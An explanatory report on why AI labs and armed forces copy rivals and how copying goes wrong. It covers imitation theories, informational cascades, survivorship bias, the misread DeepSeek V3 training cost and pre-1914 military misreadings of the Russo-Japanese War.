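# How AI labs and states copy their rivals, and what goes wrong in the copying

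## What it means to copy a rival, and to copy wrongly

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Google had a comparable language model at the time but had not opened it to the public. About ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

Companies and governments have always copied their competitors, and those that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) do the same. When a developer sees a rival release a product or publish a safety policy, it has to decide whether to follow. A defence ministry faces much the same decision when it sees foreign drones used in another country's war. Copying is often a good idea, but sometimes the copier adopts something that never worked, or copies the visible part without whatever made the original work or kept it safe. Researchers in management, sociology, economics and military history have studied this kind of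 copying, sometimes using different terms for it.

### Terms

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice from one organisation or state to others by any route, such as sale, theft, publication, hiring or a common supplier. Emulation is narrower and means deliberately copying a rival's technology, organisation or policy. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana, 2019), a dissertation on the armed forces of Indonesia and Japan, defines military emulation as the changes in an existing force that result from imitating another force's structure or doctrine (its settled ideas about how to fight). It attributes those changes to the diffusion of ideas between countries.

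Researchers use these terms differently. Chen (2026), in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, a study of military drones, notes that scholars call it "innovation diffusion" when states emulate a successful innovation, which treats the two terms as equivalent. Balzano and Giachetti (2026), in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, use "emulation" in nearly the opposite sense from this report, to mean a firm adopting something like an industry standard without a particular rival in mind.

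Their review distinguishes copying from resemblance. Deliberate imitation requires someone who sets out to imitate, an identifiable target and something that the imitator reproduces. Two labs that release similar models in the same month may both have spent a year working from the same published paper. Counting every such resemblance as emulation will greatly overstate how common emulation is.

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that develops some of the most capable AI models. A complement is something a technology needs to work well, such as trained staff, data, maintenance or doctrine. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm rather than add capability, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. An adopter usually notices a missing complement because the copy works badly, but it may not notice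 a missing safeguard until something goes wrong.

### Three ways to copy wrongly, and one way to miss out

This report uses "misadoption" as a working term for mistakes in copying a rival, since no established word covers them. Misadoption means adopting something that does not work, does not suit the adopter, or is missing a part it needs.

The simplest way to copy wrongly is to copy something that does not work. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that the processes that lead organisations to adopt efficient innovations may coexist with processes that lead them to adopt inefficient ones. If so, the popularity of a practice is weak evidence that it works. A possible example is the quality circle, a small group of employees who meet to suggest improvements to their own work. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management fashion*, followed the rise and fall of enthusiasm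 for quality circles and described the collective learning that went with it as "superstitious". But a fashion can fade for reasons unrelated to merit, so this does not prove that quality circles were useless.

A practice can also work well for the rival and still be wrong for the adopter. Posen et al. (2020) argue in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* that what is good for one group of firms may be bad for another. The same could be true of armies. According to Chen, the United States developed its drones for wars far from home, where commanders wanted constant surveillance and precise strikes, and these drones are now too expensive and complex for a high-intensity war of attrition. A country that expects to lose thousands of drones would be making this mistake if it bought the American kind.

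A copier can also go wrong by taking one part of a system without the rest. Laksmana compares two armed forces that both learned from Western models. Cold War Indonesia employed thousands of American-trained officers, yet its army never became Americanised. Meiji Japan (1868–1912) remade its forces on Western lines within a few decades. The difference was partly in what happened to officers after their courses, because Indonesia had imported the courses without a promotion system that put their graduates in charge. In Japan, a background in Western studies was a significant predictor of retiring as a three- or four-star general or admiral, and roughly half of 684 generals and admirals had one. In Indonesia, American schooling had no significant correlation with a successful career, and only around 16% of 677 army generals had any. The two shares are not strictly comparable, since the Japanese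 figure covers all Western studies and the Indonesian one only American training, but the career patterns support the same conclusion.

Whether an incomplete copy counts as misadoption depends on what the adopter wanted. Indonesia's may not have been a mistake, since its army had its own doctrine and Washington regarded the training mainly as a political tool against communism.

A missing complement can do great damage. Chen retells a case from Kuo, a professor at the Naval War College, about British and German tanks in the Second World War. Britain mechanised earlier and on a larger scale, but its planners hoped that armour alone could do the work of infantry and artillery. The Germans, who still relied heavily on marching and horses, kept their tanks together with other arms. In North Africa in 1941–42 they destroyed British armoured brigades that lacked such support, and the British recovered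 only after they put the infantry back. Britain was not copying Germany, so this is not a case of misadoption, but it shows the danger of copying a rival's tanks without the arms that support them.

An unsuitable copy can be hard to tell from an incomplete one. A reasonable test is whether the adopter could have obtained the missing part. A copy is incomplete if the lab could have hired the staff that the technique needs but did not, and unsuitable if the technique needs more money or organisational flexibility than the lab will ever have.

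All of these are errors of doing too much. An organisation can also make the mistake of ignoring a good innovation, and a fair count has to include that. Suppose a lab sees ten new practices at its rivals, six of which would help it. If it copies all ten, it makes four mistakes. If it copies none, it makes six, but a historian who looked only for bad copies would find no mistakes. Caution about copying means fewer bad copies but more missed innovations, so nobody can tell whether an organisation copies too readily without some idea of what it missed.

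Organisations fear failing to copy a rival more than copying one wrongly. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) cites earlier research according to which Japanese firms consider falling behind their rivals a more serious risk than running a deficit. It also repeats the observation that companies seldom fire managers for making the same mistake as everyone else but blame them heavily for mistakes that rivals avoided, so managers in that position will copy a lot.

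### Why organisations copy

There are three standard explanations, and they come from different fields.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition pushes states to imitate each other. No higher authority protects them, so they fear that failing to match the successful practices of others will put them in danger, and they copy those practices, especially in weapons. Resende-Santos (2007) built on this theory, neorealism, to explain why Argentina, Brazil and Chile copied European military systems and had built modern mass armies by the early twentieth century. In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) write that firms similarly imitate to keep level with rivals, but may also do so to limit rivalry. If two companies sell the same range in the same markets, each can retaliate against the other everywhere,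 so each has a reason to hold back.

However, *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, notes that scholars in the ecological school think competition makes organisations less alike, through what they call competitive exclusion. For example, a lab that cannot beat the leader at general-purpose chatbots might specialise in something else.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued instead, in "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), that when organisations are unsure what to do, they model themselves on others they regard as successful or legitimate, and so grow more alike. They called this mimetic isomorphism. On this view, copying benefits an organisation by making it look legitimate to investors, regulators and the public, whether or not its performance improves.

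The remaining explanation for copying is that other people's choices carry information. In a review with co-authors, Tamuz and Welch use "social learning" to mean changing one's beliefs after seeing what others do, seeing the results, or talking to them. If a well-informed company enters a market, it probably knows something. Copying it is often sensible, but once many others have done so, later followers may ignore their own evidence.

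Google's decision in 2023 fits all three explanations. The company had a search business to defend and a reputation as a leader in AI to maintain, and ChatGPT's popularity was good evidence that the public wanted chatbots. A single case will nearly always fit all three, so telling them apart requires comparing whom organisations copy, and when, across many cases.

| Explanation | Whom an organisation copies | When it copies | What it does if results are poor |
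|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Firms copy close rivals with similar resources; states copy the most successful powers | When a rival's move threatens its position, even if nobody doubts that the thing works | Keeps the practice only while it helps against rivals |
| Legitimacy | Prestigious organisations, or whatever most others do | When the right course is unclear and outsiders are judging | Keeps it, at least on paper, while respected peers do |
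| Information | Organisations that seem better informed, often the largest | Early, when its own evidence is thin | Drops it once the results are visible |

Lieberman and Asaba use only two classes, rivalry and information, and in their earlier paper they grouped legitimacy with information. The grouping makes sense because both motives lead organisations to follow large and prominent ones in uncertain times. The two differ in the last column, which is inferred from the motives. An organisation that copies to learn should care more about how things turned out than one that copies for legitimacy.

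*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguished three kinds of copying: copying what is common, copying organisations with certain traits, and copying what seems to have worked. It found that all three occur, each independently of the others. Uncertainty increased the copying of common practices and some copying by trait, but not copying based on results, which happened only when the results were highly conspicuous. This suggests that organisations rely more on common practice when they know least, without looking any harder at whether it works.

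Asaba and Lieberman tested whether rivalry or information better explained copying in the Japanese soft-drink industry, where companies duplicated one another's products extensively. The average pair among the ten largest firms scored 0.87 in Japan and 0.41 in the United States on a measure of overlap between two firms' product ranges, where 1 means identical. They collected data on monthly product launches by 48 Japanese firms from 1985 to 1991. For each month, they tested whether a firm was more likely to launch a product if others had done so in the previous six months. They compared the effects of launches by the five largest sellers, by firms of similar sales rank, and by firms from the same original industry, such as brewing or milk.

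Which companies firms copied depended on how new the product was. When firms entered a brand-new market, they followed the five largest companies, and moves by similar firms had no significant effect. For example, Nisshin Seiyu, a maker of edible oils with a small drinks business, launched the first honey drink in 1985, and it gained popularity slowly. Suntory, a much bigger drinks company, followed in 1986, and then many others did; 28 firms introduced a honey drink in 1989 alone. In established categories, firms followed others from the same original industry, and the largest companies had no special influence. Asaba and Lieberman conclude that firms rush into new markets mostly because of information, and match each other in established markets mostly because of competition.

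The second half of that conclusion is weaker. Firms that grew out of the same industry may share information as well as compete. The rivalry explanation also predicts more copying between firms of similar size, but similarity of size had no significant effect. Another reason for the overlap is that Japanese drinks companies own vending machines, which bring in about a third of sales, and need many products to fill them. Asaba and Lieberman warn that their data show firms launching similar things at similar times, which is not quite the same as copying.

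Still, the test can also be applied to AI. If labs copy for information, smaller ones should follow the leaders into new kinds of product, whereas if they copy out of rivalry, closely matched labs should respond to each other's updates to existing products.

### Why history, and where AI differs

AI labs have been copying one another for only a few years, and many of the results are not yet known. Armed forces and manufacturers have a much longer record. Their archives often let historians compare what an observer believed about a rival with what the rival actually had, and see how the copy turned out. This record is useful for studying how copying fails, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often, because famous successes and disasters are overrepresented in it.

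AI differs from ships and factories in at least two ways. First, software is easy to copy. A navy that wanted its rival's battleship needed a shipyard, steel and years of work, whereas anyone who obtains the file that holds a trained AI model can duplicate it in hours. The duplicate behaves as the original does, though having the file doesn't provide the means to run it for millions of users. Second, knowledge spreads quickly because researchers change employers and publish papers. Meiji Japan had to hire foreign officers to gain the kind of knowledge a lab can now gain by recruiting one engineer. For both reasons, copying in AI is probably faster than military and industrial history would suggest. But easy duplication and staff moves do much less to ensure that the copy suits its new owner or that the safeguards are copied too.

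## What an observer can and cannot see of a rival's deployment

Before an organisation can copy a rival, it has to find out what the rival has done, usually from outside. AI labs are easier to watch than most arms makers because anyone can subscribe to a competitor's chatbot and question it, and some developers publish the trained model itself. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, for anyone to download. By September, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from one popular site, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

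Even so, a rival that has the product still has to guess a good deal about it.

| What rivals see | What they can learn from it | What they still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | What it can do and where it fails | How many people and attempts it took |
| Benchmark scores | Roughly how it ranks on standard tests | Which scores the developer left out |
| Demonstrations | That something worked at least once | How often it works |
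| Technical papers | Methods, sometimes in great detail | What the developer tried without success |
| Prices | What customers pay | Whether the seller makes or loses money |
| Leaks and rumours | Plans, budgets, purchases of chips | Whether the source is right, and why it talked |

Benchmark scores can give an observer an incomplete picture, because developers choose which ones to publish. DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on 11 tests, and o1 did better on 6 of them, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1* by Epoch AI, a research institute. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) therefore went too far when they complained in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek did not mention the tests on which R1 was behind. But Epoch AI still suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since labs tend to publish scores that flatter their own models.

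Prices are just as easy to misread. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of text) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Without access to either company's accounts, Epoch AI thought most of the gap was OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. A competitor could therefore have been wrong to conclude from the prices that R1 cost far less to run.

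An observer can rarely see the full cost of a rival's product, the attempts that failed, the near misses, the safeguards inside the company or the organisation that keeps it all running. A developer has little reason to announce that a model almost caused an accident. Safeguards are hard to observe even when they work. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user cannot tell whether the model's training or a separate filter blocked it. Limits on which employees can access a model, or a committee that can stop a release, leave no trace in the product. Even a lab's public warning about its own model is ambiguous, since rivals may take it as a sign of progress.

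### Failures that drop out of sight

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell described a bias that affects anyone who learns by watching others, which he called the undersampling of failure. The organisations one can observe at any time are survivors. Many others have failed and disappeared, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. This bias can make a risky practice seem to improve performance when it does not.

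Suppose that 100 firms try a risky practice. Thirty gain 10 each and seventy lose 8 each, an average result of −2.6 per firm. Then 60 of the losers go out of business. An observer who surveys the 40 remaining firms finds 30 that gained 10 and 10 that lost 8, an average of +5.5. Even if all 40 report their results honestly, the observer will overestimate the practice's return. If a safe practice earns a steady 2, the observer will see a reason to switch, and switching will leave it 4.6 worse off on average.

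It doesn't take 60 disappearances to do this. Once 33 of the 70 losers have gone, the survivors' average is already above zero.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell gave his students a sillier example, that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody thinks this explains their success, because everyone knows that unsuccessful people brush their teeth too. People seldom make that comparison with business strategy. Denrell thought of the problem at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, where the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that most people doubted. He realised that spectacular failure requires the same qualities.

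An observer who knows how many firms tried a practice, and what became of them, can correct for the firms missing from view. Denrell thought people would often misjudge the practice even then, because they call a gamble visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it didn't. *The Failure Gap* (2026) scanned 2.4 million news articles, as well as social media and online reviews, and found that failure is under-reported well beyond business, in every domain it studied. In one case, glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil cut people's estimates of how often it fails from 30% to 7%, when the actual rate was 52%.

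The top performers may be especially poor examples to copy. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that when early success makes later success easier, the highest performers do not have the highest expected skill. This could easily apply to AI. A lab with an early hit gains users and investors, which help it build the next model, and a rival that copies the lab's management style may be copying something that had little to do with its success.

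Bankruptcy probably hides fewer failures in AI than in Denrell's account, since a few big companies do much of the work and can survive a bad year. But rivals still don't see the failures inside those companies. If a lab tries nine training methods that fail and publishes a tenth that works, its rivals get a useful paper but don't learn how many attempts failed. They also can't see the risks a lab took. A lab that shortens its safety testing and has no accident will look faster than its competitors and no less careful. If it came close to an accident, probably only its own staff will know.

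### Informational cascades

Often there are no results yet, and an organisation can see only what others have chosen. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens if everyone in this position reasons correctly. An informational cascade begins when each actor does best to follow those before it, regardless of its own evidence.

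Suppose several labs decide in turn whether to adopt a new training method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each lab has run a private test that is right 70% of the time, and it can see earlier labs' decisions but not their test results.

The first lab has only its own test, so it does what the test suggests. The second lab can work out the first lab's result from what the first lab did. If its own test agrees, it does the same. If the results disagree, they cancel out and the odds return to 50:50. We assume that an undecided lab follows its own test.

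Now suppose that both labs adopted the method. The third lab knows that there were two positive tests. Two tests are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the method is good is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%.

If the third lab's own test is negative, it has to revise this downwards:

(0.49 × 0.3) / (0.49 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%.

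That is still well above half, so the lab adopts the method even though its own test came out against it. The fourth lab knows that the third would have adopted the method whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from the third lab's decision. It is in the same position as the third and also adopts, as does every lab after it. Two rejections at the start would have produced a cascade of rejection in the same way.

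If the first two labs disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third lab is in the same position as the first. One can therefore take the labs in pairs, with every later lab following the first pair that agrees. A given pair is right with probability 0.49, wrong with probability 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. It also starts quickly, since the chance that five pairs in a row all split is only about 1.3%.

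These figures depend on what an undecided lab does. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed it tosses a coin, which hides some of the second lab's evidence and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25%.

A lab that joins a cascade is acting sensibly, because its error rate is 16% instead of the 30% it would get from its own test. But the group loses accuracy, because 21 labs that published their test results and went with the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. In a cascade, all 21 can adopt a method because of two tests, and somebody counting adopters will think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

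A well-informed leader can make the industry's decisions worse. If the first lab's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second lab should defer to the first even when its own test disagrees, and so should every later lab. The whole industry then depends on a single test and is wrong 29% of the time. If the first lab had been slightly less accurate than the others, the second would have relied on its own test, and later labs would have had more evidence to use.

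Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. In the example above, even after a thousand labs have adopted the method, a single unfavorable public test, as reliable as a lab's own, is enough to make the next lab consult its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, a line of 1,000 actors ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of ten public signals over the whole line raises this to 98%.

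A latecomer with much better evidence can also break a cascade. Here its test would have to be right more than about 84% of the time to outweigh the two tests that started the cascade. A change in circumstances, or even a suspicion of one, can break it too, because it gives actors a reason to look again.

One of the paper's possible examples of a cascade is a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could choose a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None used it in 1945, but 60% did by 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. A neighbour could see the yield from the road but had to eat the maize to judge the taste. The growers may have learned from their own experience, so this is not clear proof of a cascade.

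AI labs can often test a rival's product within hours, which gives them evidence of their own and makes a cascade less likely. Cascades are more plausible for choices whose effects are slow or hard to measure, such as how to organise a research team or what to put in a safety policy. The cascade model also leaves out rivalry, since it assumes that nobody gains or loses by what the others do.

### The $5.6 million model

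DeepSeek's training costs are probably the best-known case of outsiders misreading an AI lab. In December 2024 the company released V3, the model on which it built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nearly all of the money, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text on 2,048 chips in just under two months. Training the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, cost about $10,000.

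Right after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that it covered only the official training of V3, not the earlier research or the ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a newsletter article, repeats sceptics' longer list of omissions: salaries, data, failed training runs and other research. V3 also learned from the outputs of an R1-series model (a technique called distillation), and the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek lists for post-training can hardly include the training of that model.

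The figure became famous only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Many people took it as the whole cost of a model that could match OpenAI's best, and often as the cost of R1 rather than V3. On that reading, American companies were wasting billions on chips. According to Patel and colleagues, who strongly disagreed, the story going round was that DeepSeek was so efficient that nobody needed more computing power. Investors sold, and TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* puts the losses at about $1 trillion across the stock market, including $600 billion for Nvidia. But we can't tell from share prices why people sold. Some investors may have worried that a Chinese lab had caught up, or that R1's low price would reduce everyone's profits, and neither worry depends on the $5.6 million figure.

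The main error was comparing the cost of one training run with a whole company's budget. Patel and colleagues likened this to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as its total cost. They noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but Anthropic had to raise billions because it also had to run experiments, collect data and pay its staff. On a like-for-like comparison, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than its American rivals', which is impressive but much less startling.

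Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, with servers worth about $1.6 billion and a further $944 million in operating costs. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips. Some readers, such as TweakTown, then made the opposite mistake and treated the $1.6 billion as the cost of R1, although the two companies also used the chips for other research, serving customers and trading.

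Others suspected that DeepSeek had made the number up. Epoch AI checked it and found no evidence of this. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole run. DeepSeek's chips could have done that in the time stated while running at only 23% of their theoretical speed, so if anything the run was inefficient. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

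In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing to hide that it had more chips than people thought, but such a small figure doesn't support that suspicion. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, an older Nvidia type, and had used them in preparatory work, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. American officials had said that DeepSeek also had large volumes of the banned H100, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

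Figures for DeepSeek's overall spending leaked in August 2026, when The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* relied on two people with knowledge of the company's finances. A Chinese summary of that story, 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), puts spending on rented servers, chips and other AI computing equipment at about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. The 2025 sum is about thirty times the famous figure for V3, but DeepSeek had finished V3 by then, and nobody outside the company knows what the model cost in full. The sum fits the high estimates of early 2025 only if DeepSeek and High-Flyer had bought most of their chips earlier.

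The original number is still in use. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own language model, lists V3 at $5.576 million in a table of training costs. That figure is correct for a training run, but a ministry that used it as the budget for a national model would have far too little money.

DeepSeek's rivals also learned something true from it, that V3 was efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite using better chips and eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million). Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage over an earlier Llama model largely to better algorithms. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so competitors didn't have to infer them from the price. One method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about the text it is processing.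 V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any such improvement almost immediately. It is hard to tell how many did, because the leading American labs seldom publish their models' designs.

Part of this lesson had been available for months. DeepSeek described latent attention in its spring 2024 paper on its previous model, and American labs had already been using low-precision arithmetic, another source of V3's efficiency, for some time. V3 also needed less computing partly because it came later. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o seven months after its release, as V3 did, should have needed less than half the computing anyway.

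The efficiency was real, but it did not mean that labs could do without more chips. Before the panic, DeepSeek's chief executive had said that money had never been the company's problem, but the American ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek has since raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*) and nearly $16 billion more in October 2026 (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the main purpose of the October round was to pay for computing power.

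## How armed forces have misread rival weapons and foreign wars

DeepSeek's rivals had an accurate figure but misunderstood what it covered. Armed forces have made similar mistakes, even with years to think and their own officers on the spot. Before the First World War, European armies let their existing beliefs shape how they read good reports from a foreign war. In the same years, German naval designers planned a cruiser to match British ships that Britain was about to replace with something much stronger. In the 1970s, Soviet leaders knew the American Space Shuttle's payload capacity, guessed wrongly at the reason for it, and built a shuttle of their own.

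### The Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05

In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a naval base Russia leased from China. The two countries fought in Manchuria until 1905, and Japan won. Few earlier wars had set two large modern armies against each other with machine guns on both sides, so the great powers sent officers to watch. By April 1904, 34 foreign officers were in Tokyo (Greenwood 2020, *America's Future Commanders Observed the Russo-Japanese War*). According to Towle (1998, *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War*), the British tried harder to learn from this war than from any other foreign campaign. They sent generals and later produced three official histories.

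These officers were watching a war in which attackers suffered heavy losses. At Nanshan in May 1904, Russian troops behind trenches, barbed wire and minefields beat back nine Japanese charges in a day, as the historian Rob Citino recounts for HistoryNet. Japan lost nearly 5,000 men and took the hill only after gunboats had helped one division advance and the Russian commander had ordered a retreat. In August, Japan's first assault on Port Arthur failed, with more than 18,000 Japanese casualties.

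Observers reported the effects of machine guns openly, and Kenda (2005) quotes many of their reports in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*. Lieutenant General Sir Ian Hamilton described a Japanese position with a single machine gun that held off five Russian attacks. Lieutenant Colonel Haldane wrote that the Japanese had suffered severely wherever they attacked points armed with machine guns. A French captain, Henri Niessel, passed on a letter from a Russian officer whose company had caught a Japanese mountain battery creeping through tall crops near Liaoyang. The company fired 6,000 rounds in 90 seconds and stopped because no targets were left.

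Even so, the British army moved towards closer formations and the bayonet. In 1910 Brigadier General Kiggell, a senior staff officer, said the fighting in Manchuria had proved that soldiers win battles with the bayonet, or by making the enemy fear it. Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British forces in France, concluded that "the war of masses necessitates mass tactics", and the infantry regulations of 1911 set an average density of one soldier per square yard. Major McMahon, chief instructor at the army's School of Musketry, argued instead that one machine gun, with a crew trained for two weeks, was worth forty rifles. When the school asked for light machine guns in 1911, the General Staff refused. Kenda notes that the staff refused because they thought the guns unnecessary, not because of money.

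In its 1904 regulations, the French army told infantry to spread out and use cover, because its generals had seen Boer riflemen stop British frontal attacks in South Africa a few years earlier. By 1914 it had replaced those regulations with a doctrine of all-out attack. Ferdinand Foch, one of the doctrine's main advocates, blamed the sieges and stalemates in Manchuria on long supply lines and bad roads, which a war in Western Europe would not have. In 1909 he wrote that nothing in the Manchurian war affected the fundamental principles of fighting. He and his allies also assumed that if both sides had the new weapons, the effects would cancel out.

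The French bought machine guns mainly in response to Germany. In 1907 Charles Humbert caused a political row with a book pointing out that the German army had far more of them. That September the army's Superior War Council voted unanimously to give machine guns to all infantry formations, although its generals had not agreed on what the guns were for. By 1913 French regulations treated the machine gun mainly as an attacking weapon, and the army had written no rules for using it in defence. France had matched its rival's equipment without working out the doctrine, which makes this an incomplete copy in the sense used earlier.

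Such clear reports had little effect partly because of where the observers were posted. Greenwood points out that those with the Japanese army mostly saw attacks, and the Japanese usually won. Hamilton never saw the siege of Port Arthur, where repeated assaults failed, and RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022) attributes his conclusions to both his posting and his bias.

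Observers of the Russo-Japanese War also explained away awkward facts. Cavalry charges played little part in the war, and Towle writes that most military observers blamed poor horsemen or unsuitable ground. Few accepted that machine guns and barbed wire had made the charge suicidal. People also explained away the success of machine guns. *The Russo-Japanese War*, a 1921 review in The Spectator, noted that an earlier historian had felt obliged to argue that the guns' success in one battle did not depend on the terrain. The reviewer took this as a sign that British commanders still had doubts about the guns in 1914.

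Officers at home then chose among the reports. Observers with both armies had noted that Russian and Japanese infantry learned to spread out under fire. Conservatives in Britain denied that this was necessary and credited Japan's victory to courage and outflanking marches, and their view gradually prevailed. General Sir Montagu Gerard, who watched from the Russian side and died during the campaign, wrote what Towle judged to be some of the best reports, but the army never printed them.

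Many officers thought the war had proved them right. Roads to the Great War (2020) quotes the British general Altham, who considered the assault more important than winning the exchange of fire before it. Balck wrote in *Tactics* (1911), a German textbook, that the war confirmed the lessons of 1870–71 and left the fundamental principles unchanged. He also repeated Hamilton's remark that attachés may urge their army to imitate a foreign one, but their comrades will pay no attention.

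In the Russo-Japanese War, gunners in Manchuria fired from behind cover at targets they could not see, a method called indirect fire. Younger British officers wanted to adopt it, but senior officers overruled them. The Modern War Institute at West Point, drawing on a 2006 chapter by the retired British general Jonathan Bailey, describes what happened at Le Cateau on 26 August 1914. Brigadier General John Headlam placed his guns in the open, 50 to 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders moved theirs to cover, and Headlam ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment the British had lost the battle, though the position of the guns was surely not the only reason. Headlam later wrote the artillery's official history, in which he described indirect fire before 1914 as impractical.

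### Were the lessons really missed?

Citino thinks this familiar story is unfair because the generals studied the Russo-Japanese War closely and drew conclusions that looked logical at the time. 立川 records in *フランスから見た日露戦争* that the French General Staff alone compiled sixteen sets of lessons between December 1905 and March 1907. Citino asks readers to imagine themselves as a staff officer in 1910. Japan had repeatedly attacked trenches and machine guns, accepted terrible losses, and won. The officer would probably conclude that his own army needed the same determination, not that attack was obsolete.

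Nordlund (2013), in *The Spirit of the Age*, found similar reasoning among British war correspondents. They described the carnage directly and concluded that society should prepare to bear such losses. Nordlund traces the "lessons not learned" approach to military historians such as B.H. Liddell Hart and J.F.C. Fuller, who wrote after 1918 and knew what had happened on the Western Front.

Armies also had reasonable grounds to doubt the machine gun. According to research cited by Kenda, the US War Department worried that the guns used too much ammunition, scored few hits per round and often broke down. Michael Howard, a leading military historian, argued that the worst losses of the First World War came more from inefficiency, inexperience and the difficulty of coordinating fire with movement than from faulty doctrine. The Modern War Institute suspects that he slightly exaggerated, since British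 soldiers at the Somme in 1916 still attacked in close ranks even though the French troops beside them had found better tactics.

The revisionists are right that the generals were not ignorant, but that doesn't excuse them. To learn from the success of Japan's attacks, they had to understand why the Russian defence failed. According to Bailey, the Japanese succeeded only where Russian morale gave way, and a European army could not count on its enemy's morale failing. By the end of the war, Japanese infantry had also switched to attacking in looser formations, which Bailey compares to German stormtroop tactics of 1917. So when Britain tightened its formations in 1911, it moved away from what the Japanese had learned to do. This could be seen at the time, because it was in the observers' reports, and officers such as McMahon were making similar arguments before 1914.

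Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, filtered the evidence from the Russo-Japanese War much as Kiggell did, but he started from a better idea and read the war correctly. He was planning the battleship Dreadnought when Captain Pakenham, a British observer with the Japanese fleet, reported on a battle in August 1904. Fisher concluded from the report that future battles would be fought at very long range, which suited his plans. He rejected Pakenham's advice that each gun on a warship should aim for itself, which did not. Critics could fairly accuse him of picking what he liked, but Towle writes that he was right, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War used central control.

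### SMS Blücher

Fisher's next ships surprised Germany. In early 1905 the German navy began designing a new armoured cruiser, a type of large, fast warship with lighter guns than a battleship. Britain's latest cruisers, the Minotaur class, had 9.2-inch guns, and the Germans expected later ones to carry six or eight guns of the same size. This was a sensible guess, because navies had been improving their armoured cruisers in small steps for more than a decade and no public information suggested a sudden jump.

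The designers worked through more than a dozen versions. They considered a gun of about 9.4 inches but found it too large and expensive, and settled on twelve 8.3-inch guns. They adjusted the turret spacing in some versions to take account of the Russo-Japanese War. The result, SMS Blücher, would have compared well with the British cruisers they had in mind.

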